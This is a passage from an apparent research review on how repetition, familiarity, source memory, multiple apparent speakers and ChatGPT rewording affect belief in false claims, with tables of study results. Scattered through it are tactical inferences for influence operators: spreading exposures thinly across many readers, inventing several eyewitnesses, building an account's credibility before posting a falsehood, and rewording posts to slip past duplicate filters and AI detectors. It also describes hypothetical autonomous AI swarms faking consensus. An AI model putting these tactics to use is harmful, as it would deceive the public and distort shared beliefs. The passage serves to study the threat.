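Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed people a claim more than once before the test, so their average measures only the effect of a single earlier exposure. A campaign that posts ten thousand versions of a claim relies on further exposures having an effect too. Hassan and Barber found only four earlier studies with more than three repetitions, so they ran two more. The second, with 57 people, used the same week-long delay and six-point scale as the first but went up to 27 exposures.

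| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, 27 exposures raised the average rating by 1.23 points, and the first exposure accounted for 0.62 of that increase. The last 18 exposures added 0.09 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

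Hassan and Barber describe this pattern as logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the number of exposures adds the same amount. If that amount is b, then:

rating after n exposures = rating after the first exposure + b × log₂(n)

The gain from the nth exposure alone is b × log₂(n / (n − 1)). The second exposure adds b, the third adds 0.58b, the tenth 0.15b and the 27th about 0.05b. (Here n includes the reading during the truth rating itself.)

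On this curve, a campaign with a fixed number of exposures achieves a much larger total gain by showing a claim twice to many people than by showing it many times to a few. With 1,000 exposures, showing the claim twice to each of 500 people produces a total gain of 500b. Showing it 27 times to each of 37 people produces a gain of 4.75b per person, or about 176b in total.

The curve is only a rough description, though. If b were 0.62, the size of the first step in the second experiment, the formula would predict a rating of 6.6 after 27 earlier exposures, above the top of the scale. The best fit to all five averages has a b of about 0.23, which leaves out most of that first step. Hassan and Barber showed that a logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line, with an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.47, but they did not test it against a curve that levels off completely.

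The choice between those two curves matters a lot for a very large campaign. With a b of 0.23, a thousand exposures would raise the rating by about 2.3 points. If ratings have already levelled off by 27 exposures, the gain would stay at about 1.2 points however many more posts followed.

The samples were also small. Of the 151 people who agreed to take part in the second experiment, 57 finished it and passed the attention checks. But the general pattern of results agrees with earlier work. Arkes and colleagues found in 1991 that belief rose reliably between the first and second of six sessions but not between any later pair. DiFonzo and colleagues had people read rumours up to nine times and found that belief rose by smaller amounts as the repetitions increased.

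All 27 exposures took place in a single sitting of about an hour. A real campaign would spread them over weeks, and Hassan and Barber expect spaced repetition to have a larger effect, as it does in many studies of memory.

### How long the effect lasts

Spacing matters even more because the effect of a single exposure fades. The clearest evidence comes from *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), another registered report. Participants first sorted 64 unfamiliar trivia statements by topic. They immediately rated 16 of them alongside 16 new statements, then repeated this with different statements a day, a week and a month later. The analysis covered 567 people, 507 of whom provided data for all four sessions.

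| Time since the exposure | Repeated statements | New statements | Truth effect (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect shrank by more than two fifths after a day and by about four fifths after a month, though it remained statistically significant throughout. The meta-analysis shows no such steady decline, but it mostly compares delays across studies that also differ in their participants, statements and tasks. Henderson and colleagues changed only the delay, so their result deserves more weight on this point.

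They also take it as evidence against the idea that repeated claims gain credibility as people forget the source. Their conclusion may hold for neutral trivia. But the statements they used had no distrusted source to forget, so the experiment didn't test what happens to a claim that readers first dismiss because of who posted it.

A week after one exposure, the participants in this study showed a truth effect of 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Those in Hassan and Barber's two experiments showed effects of 0.51 and 0.62 on a six-point scale after the same delay. It isn't clear why the results differ by a factor of about two, and the gap is a reason not to base precise forecasts on any one of these experiments.

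Volume could also matter because the effect of repetition fades. A tenth exposure may add almost nothing if it comes minutes after the ninth, but it might restore what has faded if it comes a month later. The effect of several exposures is also still substantial after a week. In the same two experiments, statements that people had seen nine times scored 0.93 and 1.14 points above new ones after that delay. But none of these studies varied both the number of exposures and the delay before the test, so we don't yet know how fast the effect of heavy repetition fades.

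### Differences between people

Averages could hide large differences in how much people respond to repetition. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, 85 per cent of participants gave repeated statements a higher average rating than new ones across the four sessions. Some of the rest may have had no truth effect and rated new statements higher by chance.

*Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) tested the same people repeatedly to separate chance from lasting differences in the truth effect, the increase in belief caused by repetition. It reports two experiments, each with five sessions over 33 days, in which a total of 543 participants made 200 truth judgments each. The size of a person's truth effect was fairly stable from session to session, and it ranged from practically nothing to large. A measure of how much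 people prefer easily processed information modestly predicted the size of their effect.

De keersmaecker and colleagues found no sign of people whose belief consistently fell with repetition. But Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, had examined eight data sets and found a minority who reliably judged repeated statements less likely to be true.

The disagreement matters for how much harm a campaign could do by repeating itself. If the least susceptible people merely ignore repetition, the operator loses little by sending everyone more of it. If repetition makes some people believe a claim less, that would offset part of the campaign's gains among everyone else. The first possibility looks more likely, at least for neutral statements that nobody seems to be promoting, because the five-session design is the stronger test of whether a reversal lasts.

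### How far the results carry over

The most common objection to this research is that it uses obscure trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, about which people hold no views. Henderson and colleagues themselves doubt that their results extend to strong prior beliefs, and the smaller effects for headlines and political opinions suggest that the objection has merit. But many false claims are also about things that readers know nothing about. When the vaccine post circulated in 2020, few people knew how often the vaccine caused strokes. Generative AI can also invent incidents, statistics and quotations that nobody has seen before, and trivia is a reasonable stand-in for this kind of material.

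A second objection is that the effect may depend on people seeing a mixture of repeated and new statements, as the 2009 finding by Dechêne and colleagues suggests. In 361 of the 366 estimates that Ye and colleagues collected, the same people rated both kinds. The other five, from studies that showed each kind to a separate group, average 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too uncertain to show whether the mixture matters. Social media feeds usually contain both kinds, so the objection would matter more if AI content became so repetitive that most of a feed felt familiar.

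The shortage of experiments with heavy repetition is a harder objection to answer. Most of the evidence on more than nine exposures comes from Hassan and Barber's second experiment, a single study of 57 people rating true statements. Experiments that repeat claims by text message are closer to daily life, but they too deliver far fewer exposures than a determined operator could attempt.

Finally, a truth rating is not the same as a settled belief. Moving from 4.12 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale takes someone from undecided to leaning slightly towards "true". The rating scale is unlikely to explain the shift, because studies that made people choose between "true" and "false" found an effect at least as large (g = 0.43). Rewards for accuracy don't reliably remove the effect. But Ye and colleagues left out studies that asked about agreement or belief instead of truth, and participants in a typical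 experiment lose nothing by being wrong. The best evidence that repetition has a lasting effect comes from Henderson and colleagues, who still found a difference of 0.14 points a month after participants had seen trivia statements once, while sorting them by topic.

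## Experiments on liking, forgotten sources and overexposure

The trivia statements in truth-effect experiments usually have no particular source, and nobody gains if participants believe them. A campaign's posts come from accounts that readers may like, distrust or forget, and readers may notice that someone is pushing a claim. Separate lines of research, some much older, examine these factors. In these studies, volume again means repetition to the same person, mostly between one and 25 exposures.

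### Liking

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that contact alone is enough to increase liking. He asked 100 students to pick the more desirable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, and in 126 pairs most chose the word that was more common in print. This correlation can't show that frequency causes liking, because people may write more about things they like, so Zajonc also ran experiments. He showed people nonsense words, ideographs and photographs of faces up to 25 times, and liking rose most steeply over the first few exposures, according to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*.

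Later work complicates this picture. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking for visual material follows an inverted U, rising at first and then falling. A simple equation for such a curve is:

liking after n exposures = starting level + b × n − c × n²

Liking peaks when n equals b / 2c. If b were 0.2 and c were 0.01, liking would peak at ten exposures and return to its starting level at twenty. A curve that only levels off can also produce a negative squared term, so the equation shows a real decline only if the peak lies within the range of exposures that people received. The peak also varies with the material. Bornstein's 1989 review had already found that the size of the effect depends on the complexity of the stimulus, the length of each exposure and the delay before rating, among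 other things.

The mere exposure effect may not extend to faces. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found no such effect for them. The researchers suggest that participants may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on looks alone. Until someone resolves this, it is unsafe to assume that viewers will come to like an AI-generated presenter just because they see it often.

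Liking something is different from believing a claim. Zajonc's nonsense words contained no claims for participants to believe. A reader can enjoy an account's jokes without believing its posts about vaccines, and can come to believe that a vaccine causes strokes without liking the idea. The usual explanation for repetition's effects on both liking and belief is processing fluency, but people interpret the feeling of ease differently depending on the question they are answering.

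Liking and belief also seem to respond differently to repetition. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, truth ratings were no lower after 27 exposures than after nine, so a peak in liking doesn't mean that belief has peaked too. Liking matters for a campaign mainly when the campaign repeats a name, a face or a logo.

### Forgetting an unreliable source

In 1992 Begg, Anas and Farinacci ran four experiments that set familiarity against memory of a statement's source. They paired some statements with truthful sources and others with untruthful ones, then asked people to rate the truth of old and new statements. Familiarity and memory of the source can both make a statement from a truthful source seem true. But remembering that a source was untruthful gives people good reason to reject the statement, so only familiarity can make it seem true.

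This arrangement makes it possible to estimate each influence. Let R be the chance that someone remembers the source and follows it, and F the chance that someone who doesn't remember the source answers "true" because the statement feels familiar. The chance of a "true" answer is then:

- Truthful source: R + (1 − R) × F
- Untruthful source: (1 − R) × F

Suppose people call 70 per cent of the truthful source's statements true, 30 per cent of the untruthful source's, and 40 per cent of new statements. R is the difference between the first two rates, 0.4, and F is 0.3 / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. In this case, people call the untruthful source's statements true less often than new ones. But if R falls to 0.1 and F stays the same, they will call 45 per cent of the untruthful source's statements true (0.5 × 0.9), which is more than for new ones.

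Begg and colleagues similarly found that people rated statements from untruthful sources as truer than new statements unless the sources were especially memorable. Conditions that made it harder to use memory deliberately reduced the influence of source memory but not that of familiarity. They concluded that familiarity influences judgments without any intention on the reader's part, while using the source takes effort.

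*A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* qualifies the first half of that conclusion. Its two experiments suggest that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can learn to interpret that ease differently.

Repeating the claim affects both R and F. In *Reading is believing*, students read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source, some of them several times. Repeated statements seemed more valid whichever source they came from, and it made no difference whether students learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading. Repetition also helped them remember which source a statement came from, so an operator who posts a claim fifty times from one account makes readers more likely to remember the account as well as the claim. Since the repeated statements still gained credibility, familiarity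 seems to have had the larger effect in that experiment, at least when people remembered little about the statements or their source.

### The sleeper effect

These experiments used short factual statements. Researchers studying the sleeper effect have asked a similar question about longer messages that contain arguments. This research began with an army propaganda film that Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield showed to American soldiers during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

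A full test of the sleeper effect needs several groups. One reads a persuasive message with a discounting cue (a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source or a note saying that its conclusion is false). Another reads the same message with a reason to trust it, and a third reads no message. Everyone gives an opinion immediately and again some weeks later. Psychologists call the effect absolute if agreement rises more in the first group than in the no-message group, and relative if the distrusted message only loses less of its influence than the trusted one. Researchers also have to check that the distrusted message didn't lower agreement at first, because a later rise could then be a return to people's original opinion.

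*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. On average, the first delayed measurement came 18 days after the message. The changes below are in standard deviations, like Hedges' g.

| Group | Average change in agreement over time | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 | 47 |
| Message alone | −0.11 | 17 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 0.08 | 72 |
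| No message | 0.08 | 13 |

On average, there was no absolute sleeper effect, because people who read a distrusted message moved towards it exactly as much as people who had read nothing. But the trusted message lost influence over the same period, so the advantage of a good reputation shrank.

The average obscures a real effect that occurs under narrower conditions. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the cue must be strong enough to suppress that persuasion at first, so that it can emerge later. The cue must also come after the message, and readers must be able and motivated to think the message through. Kumkale and Albarracín used three rough indicators of this ability and motivation.

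| Reader or message | Change when the cue came before the message | Change when the cue came after it |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Issue of low relevance to readers | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Issue of high relevance | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Low or moderate prior knowledge | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High prior knowledge | 0.02 | 0.25 |

In the favourable conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. Subtracting the drift of 0.08 among people who read nothing leaves about 0.17, or some 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

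The figures that seem to favor repetition come mostly from comparisons between studies. Studies that repeated the message also tended to choose issues that readers cared about and knew about, so repetition may not have caused the difference. One experiment in the meta-analysis, by Johnson and Watkins in 1971, varied repetition directly. Agreement with a distrusted source fell by 0.08 whether people received the message once or five times. But people learned the source before they received the message, and based on the meta-analysis, we would expect no sleeper effect in that order anyway.

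Source memory seems to matter here too. In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people could recall the cue, the sleeper effect was larger when fewer people recalled it. But people may not have to forget the source completely. Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that people could still name the distrusted source when asked later, and suggested that the link between source and message had weakened. A reader might know that an account is fake and still not think of that when vaccines come up.

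This research has limits. The average study dates from 1979, 88 per cent of the data sets used university students, and the typical group with a discounting cue had only 27 people. The messages averaged about 500 words and five arguments, closer to an opinion column than a social media post.

### Labels and distrusted accounts

The sleeper-effect studies give only weak support for the fear that readers will come to believe a suspicious account's claims once they have forgotten the account. When the reason to discount a message was its unreliable source, agreement changed by just 0.02 over time. Even when people learned about the source after reading, agreement rose by only 0.09 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.21). Kumkale and Albarracín call that rise significant, but the interval includes zero. People forget messages as well as sources, so less of a message's persuasive effect remains by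 the time they forget its source.

Disclaimers produced a larger rise, of 0.22. All of them came after the message, so the effect of their wording is hard to separate from the effect of their timing. This is the more worrying result for AI, because a late disclaimer resembles a correction that follows a convincing post, or a notice at the end of a nine-minute conversation that the other party was a chatbot. By then the user has followed the arguments closely and may already have been persuaded.

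Persuasion didn't rise later when the cue came first. An early label may avoid a sleeper effect partly because it holds back less persuasion in the first place. When the cue came first, or readers had little ability or motivation to think, messages started out 0.29 above the no-message group. When the cue came last and readers were able and motivated, messages started only 0.11 above it. Adding the later changes and subtracting the drift puts the first condition at roughly 0.2 by the second measurement and the second at roughly 0.3, but samples this small can't rank them reliably.

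The advertising labels that Bell and colleagues tested barely reduced belief a few minutes later, so forgetting the labels could hardly increase belief much. An AI label doesn't mark a claim as false, and a study that Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, on the psychology news site PsyPost, suggests that this matters. People were more likely to believe false information from a source indifferent to the truth than from a liar, and repetition strongly increased belief in what the indifferent source stated. If readers see a language model as indifferent to the truth, repetition may still considerably increase their belief in claims labelled as AI-generated.

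Repeated reminders of a source might do more than a single notice. In 1953 Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the distrusted source just before asking for their opinions again. Agreement fell by 0.21 in this group and rose by 0.11 among people who got no reminder, but neither change was clearly different from zero. Weber found in 1972 that a message naming its source 22 times lost 0.76 of a standard deviation over seven weeks, while one naming it twice barely changed. But the two versions did about equally well after three weeks, so the benefit of repeating the source is far from certain. If it is real, a platform would do better to show a label every time a claim reappears than to rely on readers remembering the first one.

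### Overexposure

Forgetting the source can help a distrusted campaign, but heavy repetition gives readers more chances to notice that they are being targeted. Advertisers have long worried about wear-out, the point at which showing an ad again stops helping or starts to hurt. Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, combined experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable at about ten exposures, while memory for the ad rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth.

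Ten exposures is a guide for experiments, where people usually see the ads close together and can't scroll past them. In work reported by the advertising publisher WARC, Burton, Gollins and colleagues dispute the industry's convention of planning for three to ten exposures. They argue that their results differ from those of earlier meta-analyses partly because media have become a bigger part of people's lives.

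Studies of persuasive messages have found widely different effects of repetition on attitudes. Koch (2017), in *Again and again (and again)*, sorts them into five groups: attitudes improve with repetition, stay the same, get worse, dip and then recover, or improve and then decline. The last pattern is the most common for persuasive messages. The studies that found steady improvement mostly used drawings or meaningless syllables, which weakens the case for applying Zajonc's results to propaganda.

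The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970 that two simultaneous processes cause the rise and fall. In his view, repetition pleases people by reducing the uncertainty that comes with anything new, but it also bores them, and the boredom eventually outweighs the pleasure. Cacioppo and Petty proposed instead that the first few repetitions let people think through the arguments, before tedium or irritation sets in. If they are right, a message with good arguments would gain more from a second or third showing than one without them, so repetition and persuasive quality would reinforce each other up to a point.

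Neither theory fully accounts for readers who recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. These readers may respond with reactance, resisting the pressure by moving the other way. Koch argues that the number of exposures alone can't predict when this happens. Five placements of a product within a minute of film are more conspicuous than five spread over two hours, and people may never consciously notice a message in the background. Human propagandists have to manually adjust how noticeable their repetition is, whereas an AI system could vary the timing and wording of its posts for each reader. That might postpone the turning point, but this is an inference from the theory, since the advertising studies repeated particular ads.

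Political slogans are a closer parallel than products. Koch and Zerback, in *Wiederholung und Wahrheit* ("Repetition and Truth"), varied how often people saw one campaign slogan among several. Repetition made the slogan more credible, but only to people who already knew something about its subject. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge protects people from the effects of repetition. A slogan may be too short to mean much to someone who knows nothing about the issue, which would leave little for repetition to strengthen. There were also signs of an inverted U in credibility, not just in liking.

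The slogan result also suggests that truth ratings in trivia experiments keep rising with repetition because participants have no motive to resist. A claim about vaccines that recurs in a feed may start to look like a campaign well before the 27th exposure. In practice, however, few people see a claim so many times. In the Russian Twitter campaign that Eady and colleagues studied, exposure was so concentrated that wear-out could have affected only a small group of heavy users.

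### Trust in the source

Repetition can make a source seem more credible, though it can also make readers suspicious of it. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* reports four preregistered experiments. In the first, 90 participants saw 40 individuals make one statement each, and half of the statements were repeated. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who made them as more credible.

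The second experiment, with 65 people, matters more for influence campaigns because trust in a source carried over to its new claims. Participants first rated repeated and unrepeated statements from different sources, then judged new statements from the same sources. They gave more credit to the sources whose earlier statements they had seen repeated.

The third experiment, with 180 people, left out the initial truth ratings and found no such effect. This raised the possibility that people trust a source more only after explicitly judging its statements, which readers of a feed seldom do. But the fourth and largest experiment, with 435 people, found the effect whatever task participants did while they saw the statements. Overall, the evidence favours a real effect, but its size and reliability are uncertain because one of the four experiments did not find it.

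An operator could exploit this by having an account repeat harmless statements for months before it posts a false one. The false claim would then need less repetition. The strategy would depend on readers remembering the account, whereas a campaign with a bad reputation needs them to forget it. The account would also have to avoid repeating itself so often that it seems to be pressuring readers, and the individuals in these experiments had no obvious motive to persuade anyone.

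## Experiments with many apparent speakers and AI rewording

Readers may treat agreement among many accounts as evidence, even when one operator runs them all. In this section, "volume" means the number of apparent speakers or different wordings. The baseline is one speaker who repeats a claim just as often in the same words.

In theory, independent reports from many people should change beliefs far more than one person's repeated report. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report something if it is true than if it is false. If ten witnesses independently report the same thing, even odds should rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If one witness gives the same report ten times, the odds should rise only to 3 to 1, because the other nine reports add no evidence. Readers respond to this difference far less than they should.

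### How common a repeated opinion seems

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners, all in favour of preserving open land. Students who read one comment estimated that 57 per cent of the state's homeowners agreed with it. Those who read three comments from three people estimated 72 per cent, and those who read the same three comments from one man estimated 66 per cent.

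Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues conclude that one person making a point three times has 90 per cent of the effect of three people making it once each. That figure appears to compare the raw ratings (66 is about 91 per cent of 72), which include the support that students assumed after a single comment. Compared with one comment, three comments from one person raised the rating by 9 points and three from different people raised it by 15, so by this measure the single speaker was about 60 per cent as effective.

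The effect occurs even when people know that one person is behind all the repetition. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party, printed either once or three times, as if the email software had duplicated it. The copies raised estimates of support within the party from 38 to 44 per cent. The result was the same among the 271 students who correctly reported that they had read identical copies of one person's message.

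Knowing a group's views protects people from being misled by one member's repetition, but perhaps not for long. Students who read three versions of one party member's call for a softer position on abortion estimated support in the Belgian party at 63 per cent, against 43 per cent after one version. Their estimates for the US Republican Party, whose position they knew, did not rise. In the last experiment, 196 Princeton students read comments in favour of opening professional schools, an unpopular idea on campus. When they estimated student support straight away, one student's repeated comments had no reliable effect. When they first spent five minutes reading an unrelated article, repetition raised the estimate from 3.6 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

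These are all estimates of what other people think, and an opinion can come to seem more popular without persuading anyone. Weaver and colleagues mention a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which students who read three arguments from one fellow student were no more persuaded than students who read one.

### Headlines from one person or three

Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, measured belief itself. In three experiments with 718 people in total, participants rated how interesting they found headlines. Among these, 24 true but little-known stories each appeared three times in random order. Participants then rated how true they thought these stories and 12 new ones were, from 1 to 6.

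| What varied between repetitions | New headlines | Repeated without variation | Repeated with variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| The person sharing the headline | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised belief every time, and variation had no measurable further effect. In the third experiment, the confidence interval for the added effect of three people using their own wordings had an upper limit of 0.08 points, about half the effect of repetition alone.

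Participants only faintly remembered how many people had shared each headline. In the third experiment they recalled an average of 1.8 people for headlines that one person had shared and 2.1 for headlines that three had shared. They also estimated what percentage of social media users would believe each story. The average estimates were 56.2 per cent for new headlines, 60.0 per cent for those shared by one person and 59.9 per cent for those shared by three.

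Readers may also not see sharing as agreement, since only 11.5 per cent of participants suggested that people had shared the headlines because they believed them. An AI persona that describes its own bad reaction to a vaccine signals belief much more clearly than a stranger's photograph beside a headline, so these experiments may underestimate the effect invented witnesses could have.

### Many reports that rest on one source

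Separate accounts can repeat a claim from the same source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) showed people four invented news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four optimistic articles either each cited a different expert or all cited the same one. A control group read one article on each side. Each experiment had 240 participants, who rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

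| Material | Gain over control, different sources | Gain over control, one shared source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, with a question about sources before the rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

In the first three rows, four articles that cited one expert were almost as convincing as four that cited different experts. This may be partly reasonable, since people could assume that journalists had checked the expert's credentials. That assumption was less plausible for the student essays, and all of the optimistic essays contained the same six facts, yet the result barely changed.

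In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which kind of agreement was more believable, and half chose articles with different sources. Among these people, different experts raised agreement by 20 points and a single expert raised it by 14. Yousif and colleagues treat these increases as equal because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but each group contained only about 40 people, too few to rule out a real difference of six points.

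The bear articles show that people can discount copied reports when copying obviously adds nothing. If only one pupil saw the bear, four articles about that pupil are still evidence of only one sighting. An operator spreading a false story about an event would do better to invent several eyewitnesses than to repeat one account. For a disputed question such as the risks of a vaccine, one quoted "expert" might be enough.

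These experiments stopped at four supporting articles. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, went up to ten. Participants read mock X posts from different news outlets about genetically modified crops. They saw one post on each side, then three rounds of three posts all supporting one side. The supporting posts cited either a new expert each time or the same expert throughout. Confidence had risen in both groups by the end of the first round. It then levelled off in the group that saw the same expert but kept rising in the group that saw new ones. The first experiment, with 132 people, used posts in favour of the crops, and a second, with 146, found the same pattern with posts against them.

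The difference may be smaller in an ordinary feed. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants who badly misremembered the experts' names, and they presented the posts one after another on a single subject. Pillai and Fazio mixed each headline with dozens of others, which made sources harder to track. Together, the experiments suggest that additional speakers matter little for the first few exposures and more after that, as long as readers notice who is speaking. A thousand personas might therefore help an operator most with the few heavy users who see a claim many times.

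### The experiment with ChatGPT paraphrases

Dash and colleagues came closest to testing what an AI campaign would do. Their 1,200 participants matched the US population in age, sex and party loyalty. The posts came from two real campaigns of 2020. #StopTheSteal spread false claims of fraud in the presidential election, and #Plandemic claimed that an elite was using Covid-19 to gain money and power. For each campaign, participants read a page of ten posts, seven of which repeated one message, either word for word or as reworded by ChatGPT. A control group read other posts. Participants answered questions immediately after each page.

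The table gives the differences from the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Copied posts | Reworded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (six-point scale) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) |
| Belief in a related claim (six-point scale) | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) |
| Belief in the broad narrative (six-point scale) | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) |
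| Perceived consensus on the broad narrative | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) |

Neither version reliably raised belief. All six belief estimates were above zero, so a small effect is possible, but seven repetitions on one page shifted belief by at most 0.13 points.

The headline finding, that rewording raised perceived consensus and copying did not, makes the evidence that rewording works better look much stronger than it is. The estimated increase was 1.73 for reworded posts and 1.20 for copied ones, each with a margin of error of about 1.5, so only the first is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between them was 0.53, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to 2.02, so copying could even be the more effective of the two. If the true difference is 0.53, a study would need about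 sixteen times as many participants to detect it reliably.

The effect of rewording is also small if the consensus scale ran from 0 to 100. Pillai and Fazio's third experiment used that scale, and repetition raised the estimate by nearly four points. The study also had almost twenty planned comparisons, so one result this strong (p = 0.022) could be chance. The experiment fits the older finding that repetition makes a view seem more common, but it doesn't establish that AI paraphrases do this better than copies.

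Reworded posts seemed to affect Republicans more than Democrats. They raised Republicans' belief in the exact claim by 0.30 points more and their perceived consensus by 3.4 points more. Dash and colleagues had not planned these analyses. They checked party and familiarity as possible influences on every outcome and reported only the significant results. The confidence interval for the difference in belief also starts at 0.005, just above zero. The pattern is plausible because Republicans already found the claims more believable, but a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

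The clearest result was that people who had seen seven identical posts were less willing to share one of them than people in the control group. Dash and colleagues suggest that the repetition irritated readers or that the post no longer seemed new. Irritation at being targeted doesn't easily explain why only identical posts had this effect, since participants rated both kinds of post almost equally on intent to persuade (5.1 and 5.2 out of 6). The difference in willingness to share between identical and reworded posts was again not statistically significant. An earlier abstract of the study, *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*, reported that reworded posts increased willingness to share, but the published analysis found no such increase.

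Rewording may have the more practical advantage of getting posts past filters. X has announced that it would suppress duplicate posts. The five AI-text detectors that Dash and colleagues tried on the election posts averaged between 51 and 64 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts already posting slightly varied AI versions of the same messages. A reworded post that gets past moderation gains exposures, even if each exposure has no more effect than exposure to an exact copy would.

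### Whether the design hid a larger effect

Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound on what such campaigns can do, partly because participants didn't judge repeated and new claims side by side, and the truth effect may depend on that contrast. But if it does, the standard experiments, which do include that contrast, may overstate the effect of repetition when someone weighs a single claim, as a parent does when deciding whether to vaccinate a child.

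A better reason is the choice of campaigns, whose claims were about four years old by the 2024 experiment. Many people had already seen and rejected them, and average belief was between 2.5 and 2.9 on the six-point scale. The control group had lived through the same campaigns, so the study could measure only the effect of seven more exposures. Consistent with this, reworded posts raised perceived consensus more among people who knew less about the subject, although that analysis was exploratory too. A newly invented claim might gain more from repetition.

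Participants saw all the posts in one sitting instead of over weeks, which could have made the effect smaller, but they also answered before it had time to fade, which could have made it look larger.

Seven repetitions in ten posts may also have made the campaign too obvious. Dash and colleagues call this number exaggerated when they discuss the high ratings for intent to persuade, though elsewhere they say it closely resembles real campaigns. A subtler campaign would arouse less suspicion but also give each reader fewer repetitions, and this experiment can't show which change would matter more.

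### The argument about AI swarms

The paraphrased posts in that experiment were fixed and couldn't reply to readers. Schroeder and colleagues are concerned with a more capable system, the malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

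They argue that the agents join many separate communities, learn how people in each one talk, and then promote the same narrative in each community's style while liking one another's posts. In their account, members see agreement among people who seem unconnected, conclude that most people hold the view, and adjust their own opinions to fit. Members may also pass the message on, which makes the false majority look larger. The agents could also compare reactions to many versions of the message to find out which ones work.

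Most of this doesn't require an autonomous swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from coordinated synthetic personas, which spread varied but aligned content under human direction. One person directing a few hundred such personas could already fake a consensus. Autonomy would make the operation cheaper and quicker to adapt, but it would change little of what readers see.

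Laboratory evidence shows that repetition makes an opinion seem more common, and that a series of independent experts is more convincing than one expert quoted repeatedly. But in Pillai and Fazio's experiments, three people were no more convincing than one. The evidence that perceived consensus changes beliefs is weaker. Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions based on peer norms more than evidence, but participants in the Dash experiment thought a false narrative was more widely accepted without reliably believing it more themselves.

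Perceived consensus could do harm even if it doesn't change private beliefs. Someone who thinks most neighbours distrust a vaccine may stop recommending it, and a politician may drop a policy that seems unpopular. Schroeder and colleagues add that learning about fake accounts could make people distrust genuine ones, so an operator might benefit even if the fake accounts are exposed.

They present these harms as conditional, since growing scepticism, a move to smaller groups or verified news outlets, or platforms' need to keep their human users could limit them. They acknowledge that the Russian Twitter operation of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions. They think it was held back by the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would remove. But AI would help such an operation only if labour was the main obstacle, and not if people ignored the posts or had already made up their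 minds.

### Experiments with AI accounts

Researchers have begun to place AI agents among human participants, though often for purposes other than testing a campaign. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) has one of the designs closest to such a test. Each participant discussed a topic in a group chat with three AI agents and recorded an opinion and confidence level after each of four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two agreed with the participant, and in the last, one opposed at first and the others gradually joined it. Because there are always three agents, this design can separate the effect of agreement among them from the effect of adding speakers.

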